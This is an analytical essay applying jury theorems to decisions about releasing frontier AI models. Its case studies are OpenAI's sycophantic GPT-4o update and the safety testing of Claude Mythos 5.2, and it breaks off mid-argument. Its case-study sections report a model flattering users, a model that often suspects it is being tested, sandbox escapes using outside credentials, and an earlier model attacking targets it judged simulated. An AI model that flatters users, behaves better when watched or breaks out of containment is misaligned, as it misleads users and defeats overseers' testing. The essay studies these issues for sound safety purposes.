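# When Collective Decisions Correct Errors Better Than Centralized Control over Risky AI Releases

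## Release decisions and Condorcet's jury theorem

A release decision determines whether people outside the organisation that built an AI system may use it, and on what terms. The decision can have serious consequences for a frontier model, one among the most capable of its time, because the abilities that make it useful to a programmer or a biologist may be just as useful to a criminal, and because it may behave in ways its developer did not intend. The developer usually decides, but a government, a board, outside testers or the public sometimes have a say too, and people disagree about how much influence each should have.

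That disagreement is partly about legitimacy (who has the right to decide) and partly about accuracy (who would decide correctly more often). Mathematicians have studied the accuracy question since the eighteenth century, mostly for juries and voters. Their results, called jury theorems, give conditions under which a larger group is more likely to decide correctly than a smaller one or a single person.

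To apply a jury theorem, we have to reduce the decision to a yes-or-no question about whether a system is safe enough to release. A company can also restrict access, release in stages or pause, but it can usually decide on these one yes-or-no question at a time. A mistaken release means releasing a system, or keeping it running, when it isn't safe enough, and a mistaken hold means withholding or stopping one that is. Being stricter reduces mistaken releases but increases mistaken holds, without making anyone's judgment more accurate. Reducing both errors at once requires better judgment or a better way of combining the judgments people already have.

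### One authority, a group, or everyone for themselves

Under centralized control, one person, company or agency can decide alone. In a collective decision, several people or bodies combine their judgments under a rule such as majority vote. In a third arrangement, many actors each decide for themselves, without needing the others' agreement. Simple arithmetic shows that confusing this third arrangement with a collective decision is a serious mistake, though people tend to group them together because both involve many deciders and count as "decentralized".

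In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared ways for an organisation to accept or reject projects when its members make mistakes. In a committee, a project needs a set number of approvals. In a polyarchy, it needs only one. In a hierarchy, it needs approval from every level, not just from the boss. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) has the simplest version, with two judges who each approve a given project with probability *p*. The project goes ahead with probability *p*(2 − *p*) if either approval suffices, and *p*² if both are needed. If each judge would wrongly approve a dangerous system 40% of the time, it would go ahead 64% of the time under the first rule and 16% under the second.

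With three judges, each right 60% of the time about safe and dangerous systems alike, and each erring independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | A dangerous system gets out | A safe system stays back |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 40% | 40% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 35% |
| Any one of three can release | 78% | 6% |
| All three must approve | 6% | 78% |

Only the majority improves on the single judge in both columns. The gap between majority rule and letting any one judge approve release also widens as the number of judges grows, even when the judges are good. Suppose eleven developers all have the same dangerous system, and each is right 90% of the time. If they vote, a majority wrongly approves release about three times in ten thousand. If each can release the system alone, it is released 69% of the time. This is the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an action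 to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can take it alone. It matters most where developers publish their models' weights.

### The theorem of 1785

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the first jury theorem in 1785, in an essay that Swetz and Barnett call a pioneering application of probability theory to social questions. Take an odd number *n* of judges, so that there are no ties. Each is right with the same probability *p*, which is the judge's competence, and their errors are independent. If *p* is above one-half, a majority is more likely to be right the more judges there are, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The chance is

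$$P_n = \sum_{m=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{n-m}$$

Here *m* is the number of judges who are right. The sum runs over every value of *m* that makes a majority, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose those *m* judges. Siscoe (2022), in *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, works through an example with three jurors of competence 0.6. All three are right 21.6% of the time. Each of the three ways for exactly two to be right adds 14.4%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

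Larger groups do better when each judge's competence *p* is above one-half, because added judges are then more likely to correct a wrong decision than to overturn a right one. Suppose two judges join a group that has already voted. They can change the outcome only if the margin was a single vote and both vote against the majority. If the earlier votes cancel out except for the last one, the newcomers correct a wrong decision with probability (1 − *p*)*p*² and overturn a right one with probability *p*(1 − *p*)². With *p* = 0.6, these probabilities are 14.4% and 9.6%, so going from one judge to three raises the chance of a correct decision by 4.8 points, from 60% to 64.8%. As the group grows very large, that chance approaches certainty because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles close to *p*, which is more than half.

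The same argument runs backwards when *p* is below one-half, and then the best group has one member.

| Number of judges | Majority right, competence 0.6 | Majority right, competence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

For a panel of a size that a company or an agency could plausibly convene, competence matters more than numbers. A single judge with competence 0.8 is right more often than a majority of eleven judges with competence 0.6, which is right 75% of the time. If the eleven judges' competence rises to 0.7, their majority is right 92% of the time. People who cite the theorem tend to focus on the bottom row, or on still larger groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, report that a majority of 100,000 voters with competence of only 0.51 would be right with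 probability 0.99999999987. But nobody has 100,000 independent expert opinions on whether a frontier model is safe.

### What has to be true of the judges

The theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer before anyone votes. Some critics doubt that political questions have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats vagueness as the more common problem. It gives the example of a presidential election, where it is unclear whether voters should pick the candidate who best serves the public good or the one who best satisfies their preferences. Release decisions have the same problem, because "safe enough" has a correct answer only relative to a standard of acceptable harm. Two reviewers with different standards can disagree without either being wrong. Once they agree on a standard, the remaining question is mostly factual, though often nobody can check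 the answer at the time.

The judges must also be trying to find the correct answer. Rival companies voting on whether one of them may release a product would also be considering their own interests. More surprisingly, even judges who want the correct answer may vote against their own evidence. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2016) describes a juror, one of eleven, whose own evidence points to guilt. Her vote matters only if the other ten split evenly, which would make the evidence six to five for guilt, hardly enough to convict. So she votes to acquit. If all eleven reason this way, they acquit unanimously, even when they all hold evidence of guilt. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that many real voters do this, since most people also care whether their own vote is sincere. Their doubt seems right for expert panels whose members sign their opinions.

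Condorcet's theorem helps with both errors, blocking safe systems and releasing dangerous ones, only if judges are better than chance when the system is safe and also when it is dangerous. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose nine systems in ten are safe, and reviewers pass 95% of the safe ones but catch only 30% of the dangerous ones. Each reviewer is right about 89% of the time overall, yet a majority of 101 such reviewers would miss practically every dangerous system, while a single reviewer would catch three in ten.

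The wording of a question can make reviewers more likely to be wrong than right. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, raised this as an objection to jury theorems in general: when one answer is much more specific than the other, people will rarely recognise it even when it is true. A climate panel may easily see that temperatures will rise and still fail to see that they will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. A reviewer asked whether a model has one particular, never-observed way of causing harm faces a similar problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann think Estlund overstated the objection, since it applies only when the options are very unequal in specificity, but rare dangers may well be such a case.

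The theorem also assumes independence, which means that, given the truth, one judge's error does not make another's more likely. Keeping judges apart does not guarantee this, because their errors can have common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get it wrong. The same happens if they all rely on one faulty theory, or even if the weather gives them all a headache. In each case, learning that one economist was wrong is a reason to expect that the next one was too. Reviewers who never meet but all read the same test results can err together for the same reason.

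### Which conditions can give way

Of these conditions, equal competence is the easiest to drop. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) explains that the probability of a correct majority still approaches one as the group grows if average competence stays above one-half by some fixed amount and errors are independent. The average can even fall towards one-half as the group grows, provided that its excess over one-half shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the number of judges. *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for the theorem to hold when members differ in competence.

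When judges differ in competence, adding more of them does not always make a panel more accurate. If one judge with competence 0.9 sits with four whose competence is 0.6, a simple majority of the five is right 79% of the time, while the best judge alone is right 90% of the time. In theory, weighting the votes solves this problem. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* entry, the most accurate rule gives each independent judge a weight proportional to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the judge's competence. The 0.9 judge then outweighs the other four combined, so the most accurate rule for this panel is to let that judge decide alone. This is the clearest mathematical case for centralized control, but it depends on knowing who the best judge is, and reliable scores are scarce where few past decisions have had a clear outcome.

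Condorcet also treated the two errors as equally likely, and a simple majority treats them as equally bad. Sah and Stiglitz show how to adjust the rule when they are not. Their adjustment uses a ratio, which is the share of bad projects times the loss from accepting one, divided by the share of good projects times the gain from accepting one. If the ratio is 1 and judges are equally prone to both errors, simple majority is best; the higher the ratio, the more approvals the committee should require. If nine systems in ten are safe and a mistaken release does ninety times as much harm as a mistaken hold, the ratio is 10, and a committee of eleven judges with competence 0.6 should require nine approvals. This supermajority still pools everyone's judgment, whereas giving every member a veto would also block nearly all safe systems.

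Arrhenius and Markström report that the theorem still holds without full independence if the average correlation between pairs of judges is small enough, and that negative correlation, where one judge tends to be right when another is wrong, helps. For example, in a model with an opinion leader, each judge copies the leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. Large groups still approach certainty if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is each judge's competence. The limit is 44% at competence 0.9 but about 17% at 0.6, so fairly little deference is enough to keep a group of mediocre judges from approaching certainty.

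### Can the premises hold together?

Dietrich (2008) argued in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that the theorem's competence and independence conditions are in tension, so checking each one separately is not enough. He and Spiekermann later developed this argument.

Whether a reviewer is "more often right than wrong" depends on which cases are counted. Across all release decisions, a careful reviewer is probably right more often than not, but reviewers' errors are correlated because the shared evidence sometimes misleads everybody. Looking only at cases in which everything the reviewers share is the same, including the test results, the prevailing theory and the time pressure, removes this correlation, so one reviewer's error no longer helps predict another's. But some of these narrower sets consist entirely of cases in which the standard tests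 missed the dangerous ability, and there a reviewer who trusts the tests is worse than chance. The choice of cases therefore involves a trade-off between the theorem's assumptions of competence and independence, and no intermediate set seems to satisfy both.

Dietrich and Spiekermann give a numerical example in which a large group does worse than a single judge. Half of all problems are easy, and each judge gets them right with probability 0.99. The other half are difficult, and there the probability is 0.49. A single judge is right 74% of the time, which looks more than competent enough. The majority of a large group is right on nearly every easy problem, but because each judge is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on a difficult one, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on those as the group grows. Overall, the majority is right about 71% of the time with 101 judges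 and about 51% with 10,001.

Their reply is a revised theorem with a weaker premise and a weaker conclusion. Judges can do worse than chance on some problems, as long as they have a tendency to competence. This means that, for any given distance from one-half, problems on which competence is that far above one-half are at least as common as problems on which it is that far below. (The example just given fails this test because it has no problems at 0.51 to balance those at 0.49.) If judges are also equally competent, and independent once everything they share is held fixed, then larger groups are still more likely to be right. However, their accuracy no longer approaches certainty, but the share of easy problems (those on which competence exceeds one-half) plus half the share of problems on which competence equals one-half.

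Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of being right on four problems in five and a 40% chance on the rest. One judge is right 56% of the time, a majority vote of eleven 65%, and a majority vote of 101 about 79%. Adding more judges then helps very little, because the limit is 80%. When shared evidence misleads the judges, this limit is the shared-evidence ceiling, and adding more people who read the same evidence cannot raise it.

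This means giving up Condorcet's claim that huge groups are infallible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading theorems that reach that conclusion as arguments against their own premises. We can keep the claim that bigger groups do better if we assume a tendency to competence, which is more believable but still a substantial assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that accepting it requires only some rough inequalities, not exact knowledge of anyone's competence. That helps with court cases or medical diagnoses, where there are many past decisions to learn from. It helps less with frontier models, because there have been few release decisions, each new model may be dangerous in a way the last one wasn't, and we may never learn whether an unreleased system was safe. For these decisions, a tendency to competence seems to be only a reasonable guess.

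Discussion is a risk under the classical theorem because it makes judges' errors more alike, but the revised theorem leaves more room for it. Whatever the judges tell each other becomes part of their shared evidence, so they may learn from each other and still vote independently in the sense the theorem requires, as long as they don't copy one another's votes. Discussion can still go badly when a group follows a confident leader or passes around a misleading fact. But if poor evidence is what limits the group's accuracy, only better evidence can raise that limit, and one person who shares an overlooked test result can help the group more than fifty extra votes.

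### From the theorem to actual decisions

Applying this to a particular release means asking who decided, whether the judges were better than chance, whether their errors were independent, and how long correction took.

The answer to the first question depends on the rule used in practice, whatever the organisation chart shows. A board that always follows its chair is a single authority, and an industry in which any company can publish on its own is not a committee, even if the companies confer. The question about competence needs separate answers for mistaken releases and mistaken holds, because a good average can easily hide a failure to spot danger. For independence, the evidence and assumptions the judges shared matter more than whether they spoke to each other.

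Condorcet's theorem covers a single vote that takes no time and that nobody revisits, so it leaves out the time needed to correct errors. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, counts the timeliness of decisions as one aspect of human fallibility, along with the limited information that people can extract from what they see. Judges need time to become competent, and a larger group may have less time per person. In a model by Arrhenius and Markström, competence starts at one-half and rises linearly with study. If three weeks of study bring one judge to 0.8, dividing those weeks among three judges brings each only to 0.6, and their majority is right 65% of the time. The group does better than the single judge only if its members, by learning from each other, improve more than twice as fast as a person working alone. It does better for every amount of total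 study time only if they improve more than three times as fast.

But the three judges would finish in one week instead of three. Sah and Stiglitz likewise expect the shortest delays from committees whose members all evaluate at the same time, and the longest from chains of approval in which each level waits for the one below.

The speed of correction after a decision may matter even more. A single authority with competence 0.6 is wrong 40% of the time, while a committee of eleven equally competent judges is wrong 25% of the time. If the authority takes two days to notice and reverse an error and the committee takes ten, the authority spends an average of 0.8 days in error per decision and the committee 2.5. The authority therefore does less damage, despite being less accurate, if harm builds up steadily and stops when the decision is reversed. If the harm is immediate or nobody can reverse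 the decision, the speed of correction doesn't matter, and the committee's greater accuracy is worth waiting for.

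## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: a large group of users outweighed a few testers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to seek approval at the expense of being right or useful. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published an unusually frank account of its decision to launch.

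OpenAI decided alone, so this was centralized control. But it weighed several judgments, roughly as a committee would, and favored those of many users over those of a few specialists.

### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI checks an update in several ways before launch. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and ordinary conversation. Safety evaluations mostly test whether the model might help malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and the company looks at how they rate and use it. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check".

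In April the offline evaluations and A/B tests generally looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred the answers of this version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether those impressions alone justified holding back an update that had tested well. It launched the update, and a week later it wrote that this had been "the wrong call".

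Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company overrode a diagnosis it could have tested, which is much harder to excuse than overriding a vague unease.

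The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once, and OpenAI's staff spent the weekend watching usage and feedback. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

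### Why more users did not help

Users in the A/B test showed OpenAI which answers they liked by rating them, choosing between pairs and coming back. Nobody asked them whether the model was flattering them. Users' approval is a good reason to release an update if they like it because it is more helpful, but it misleads the company if they like the update because it flatters them.

Suppose that a user prefers the new version 70% of the time when the update is sound and 80% of the time when it is sycophantic. As a judge of whether to release, that user is right 70% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. If both cases are equally common, average competence is 45%, which is worse than chance, and in a large trial a majority will approve every update of either kind. A bigger trial measures more precisely how much people like the update, but that was never in doubt. (A suspicious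 analyst could even treat unusually high approval as a warning sign.)

The offline evaluations had a simpler defect: OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, so good scores on the other checks were almost no evidence of whether the update was sycophantic. OpenAI could have had such a test, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

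The user trial also shared a source of error with the training it was supposed to check. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main score that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It then tested the updated model partly by counting thumbs up and thumbs down. If users' ratings reward flattery, they biased both the training and the test.

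There is good evidence that ratings can make models sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined five leading assistants and the human preference data behind such systems. According to the summary in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), all five were sycophantic, and people tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. In one of the 2023 experiments, reinforcement learning made a model more likely to give slanted feedback and to bend its answers towards the user's beliefs, though there was no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains the mechanism mathematically. A scoring model trained on people's choices can learn to reward agreement, and harder training against its scores increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are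 overrepresented among the high-scoring ones.

But preferences are not the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several families of models at each stage of training and found that some kinds of sycophancy, such as validating the user, rise sharply during the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. People also seem to like flattery only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made thirty kinds of decisions, some with a normal chatbot and some with one instructed to be more sycophantic. They found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable.

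That makes it puzzling that the users in OpenAI's trial liked HH. One possible explanation is that people enjoy compliments at first but find them grating after many answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### How much each vote should count

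The logarithmic rule for weighting votes by competence goes back to *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), by the economists Nitzan and Paroush. They considered people who share a goal but differ in their ability to judge what would serve it, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments.

To see where the weights come from, suppose that holding and releasing are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. A judge with competence *p* votes to hold with probability *p* if holding is right and 1 − *p* if it is wrong. Such a vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of holding by *p*/(1 − *p*). With independent judges we can multiply these factors together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. So each judge *i* should have the weight

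$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and the side with the larger total wins. A judge with competence one-half gets a weight of zero. Below one-half the weight is negative, so the judge's vote for one side counts as evidence for the other.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) lists the main assumptions: the judges err independently, the two answers are equally likely initially, and each judge's competence is known. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* adds that the judges must want the same thing. OpenAI's case fits this last condition poorly, because whether a user returns the next day also measures commercial success.

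An invented panel, loosely based on the GPT-4o decision, has two testers with competence 0.7 who vote to hold the update and three other signals, each with competence 0.4, that favour release. A simple majority releases the update by three votes to two. Under the optimal rule, each tester has a weight of 0.85 and each signal −0.41. The testers contribute 1.69 towards holding. Because the signals' weights are negative, their three votes for release add another 1.22 towards holding, for a total of 2.91, which corresponds to a 95% chance that holding is right. Over many decisions by this panel, a simple majority would be right 54% of the time and the weighted vote 76%.

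OpenAI wouldn't have had to treat users' approval as a reason to hold the update. Doing so sounds perverse, and *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) warns that the optimal weights can cause problems in real life. The following table keeps the two testers' competence at 0.7 and varies that of the three signals.

| Competence of each signal | Weight of each signal | Chance that holding is right | Weighted vote |
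|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.41 | 95% | Hold |
| 0.5 | 0 | 84% | Hold |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 62% | Hold |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 30% | Release |

The verdict changes when the signals' competence reaches about 0.64. If OpenAI thought its metrics were about as reliable as its testers, it combined the votes correctly when it decided to launch, and its mistake was in estimating how reliable the metrics were.

Assuming even starting odds also favours the testers. If nine updates in ten are sound and the three signals are worthless, two objections from testers with competence 0.7 leave a 38% chance that the update should be held. Releasing is the better choice unless a mistaken release does at least 1.65 times as much harm as a mistaken hold. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* extends the rule to decision-makers with biases and preferences of this kind, and sets out when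 it amounts to a simple majority, a qualified majority or following the best expert. So the case for holding the update depended on both how good the testers were and how much harm OpenAI expected from a sycophantic model. The company has said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice wasn't a primary focus at the time.

### Why the weights are hard to know in advance

Competences of 0.7 and 0.4 are easy to assign after the fact but hard to estimate before a launch. Each judge's record would be too short to rely on, because OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch. Someone who guessed at random would get at least four of five such decisions right 19% of the time. Estimating a competence of 0.7 to within ten percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about eighty decisions.

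The formula also fails when testers have short records. A tester who was right five times out of five has an estimated competence of 1, and therefore an infinite weight that overrules everyone else. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious rule for small samples, which sets each weight to the estimated competence minus one-half. This keeps the weights finite but cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding expert. They also note that no rule is best for every set of unknown competences.

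The people who assess the testers can also make mistakes. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges whose own errors bias their estimates of experts' competence. For example, if a manager who is right 70% of the time grades testers by how often they agree with the manager, a tester who is right 90% of the time will appear to be right only 66% of the time. Grading testers against A/B results would be worse, because they would lose marks whenever they noticed something the A/B tests had missed.

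Commentators disagreed about how obvious the mistake was. In a note also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he thought OpenAI's biggest miss was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The AI newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, estimating that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release and noting that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky because models often seem a little weird during development. Both seem partly right. A company that stopped for every uneasy tester would release very little, but these testers' job was to judge the model's tone, and none of the favourable numbers measured flattery.

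### Correction by complaint

OpenAI's process for judging the update before launch failed. Finding and undoing the error afterwards went much better, at least at first, and also depended on large numbers of people.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2006 that this kind of correction is central to why democracies can make good decisions. She compared the jury theorem with a theorem that diverse groups of problem solvers can beat groups of the ablest ones, and with the philosopher John Dewey's view of democracy as a form of experiment, which she preferred. In Dewey's view, people with different experiences pool what they know, discuss it, try a policy and find out how it works. They then use elections and protests to tell the government what went wrong. The jury theorem leaves out this discussion and feedback because it describes a single vote by independent judges.

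ChatGPT's users had no vote on the rollback, so the analogy with democracy is partial. But their complaints had advantages over their ratings. Users who complained could choose what to complain about and write that the chatbot was fawning, which a thumbs-up button can't record. Other people could also check the evidence. For example, when one user asked about a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Readers could see the problem with that answer without a majority vote, and OpenAI learned more from a few such examples than from its whole user trial.

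Central control then let OpenAI fix the problem quickly. Because it ran the model on its own servers, it could replace the model for everyone without asking permission. It could not have done this if it had published the weights.

However, complaints only correct errors that people report. In Anderson's case study, community forestry groups in South Asia learned less than they could have because they suppressed women's participation. The people most at risk from a flattering chatbot may be the least inclined to object. In March 2025, before HH existed, OpenAI's leaders were getting emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking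 to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases were not confined to the few days of HH, and it is unclear from the reporting how many would have happened anyway.

The rollback fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, because an earlier one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was sycophantic too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly acknowledged that the last couple of updates were. OpenAI corrected the version that annoyed vocal users within days, but took more than four months to replace the milder GG with a new, less validating default model, GPT-5, in August.

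### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those with a model's personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Under the weighting rule, these changes would give testers more weight and add a signal that measures sycophancy directly.

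For GPT-5, OpenAI went further and made a sycophancy score part of training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main model scored 0.052 on an offline test of sycophancy, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI produced these figures itself, and a model trained to lower a sycophancy score would probably do well on similar tests. But there is some support from outside the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over long conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again with help from more than 170 mental health experts.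 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

This evidence is about the models and bears only indirectly on the launch process. GPT-5 could have become less sycophantic through training alone, even if OpenAI still let the metrics override testers' doubts every time. The commercial pressure also remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and their feedback was now pushing OpenAI to make its models warmer again. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

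More recent comparisons suggest that sycophancy is still common but not growing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time. They also found that their normal chatbot, although sycophantic, brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, because it still gave them useful information. Of the 249 researchers they had surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse. This is somewhat reassuring about everyday decisions, but the experiment wasn't designed to detect the rare, severe cases that the Times reported.

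*FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in multi-turn conversations and found them often sycophantic by default. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight but also made them colder. In conversations designed to catch excessive coldness, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A launch test that measured only flattery would have shown the improvement but missed the added coldness.

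## Safety testing of Claude Mythos 5.2: many testers relying on the same evidence

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update without testing for the fault that later led it to withdraw the update. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, launched on 9 November 2026, for a long list of faults, and outside organisations also examined the model. This seems much closer to Condorcet's panel of judges, except that the outside organisations got part of their evidence from Anthropic, and much of all the testers' evidence came from tests that the model may have recognised as tests.

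### Who examined the model, and what they could see

Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone can use it, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The safeguards address misuse by people, which is a separate problem from misalignment, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions.

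Anthropic had access to the most evidence. Its system card, the document of test results that it publishes with a model, covers the model's conduct during training and pilot use, automated audits of its behaviour, and attempts to read its internal states. The company rated the misalignment risk "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed after reading the card, but was unimpressed by the method. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold.

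METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, assessed how far the model could carry out AI research. It could send the model tasks and had some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR was not paid for this work, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

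The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version for misalignment. Of these three organisations, only Anthropic and UK AISI ran their own tests on the question behind the "low" rating. METR's work on capabilities is relevant to how much harm a misaligned model could do, but a jury theorem applies only to judges who answer the same question. Anthropic made the decision with advice, and neither outside body had a vote.

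### When the model suspects a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, every tester sees the better behaviour, so their errors have a common cause.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model would do something dangerous in 5% of real tasks of a certain kind, but never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test runs. A thousand test runs would then produce about two dangerous actions instead of fifty. If five organisations each did a thousand runs, they would see about ten in total and agree that the rate is 0.2%. The extra runs would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be far below the true rate of 5%.

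A model's suspicion that it is being tested, though, matters only as far as it changes what the model does. The model might suspect a test and act exactly as it would anyway, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. It might also be suspicious all the time, including in real use, and then its behaviour in tests would be a fair sample.

There is little evidence on how awareness of being tested affected the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to score transcripts of its automated audits. In 43% of them, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how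 much. The objection seems right, because without that estimate nobody can tell how far to discount a good result.

One of the most encouraging results has the same problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The drop could be due to better training or to the model becoming better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic had already disagreed about which of these explained the improvement in models after Mythos 5. Polling more experts on the same figures would show only which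 explanation most of them believe. To find out which is right, someone would have to change whether the model believes it is being tested, keep everything else fixed, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, since a model trying to pass would have avoided it. Models sometimes do something harmful in a test after reasoning that the scenario isn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied one such case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and recommended still treating the behaviour as important evidence. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

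### Dietrich and List's result

*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004), by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, shows how shared evidence affects a jury. In Condorcet's model, the truth affects each juror's vote directly, so every vote gives new information about the truth. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects votes only through a body of evidence that all the jurors share.

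In the model of a release decision, the system is either safe or dangerous. The test results are imperfect evidence of which it is, so even a perfect reader of them would reach the right conclusion only with some probability *e*. Each judge agrees with the perfect reader with probability *r*, which is above one-half. Given the test results, the judges' reading mistakes are independent of each other, and no judge has any other information.

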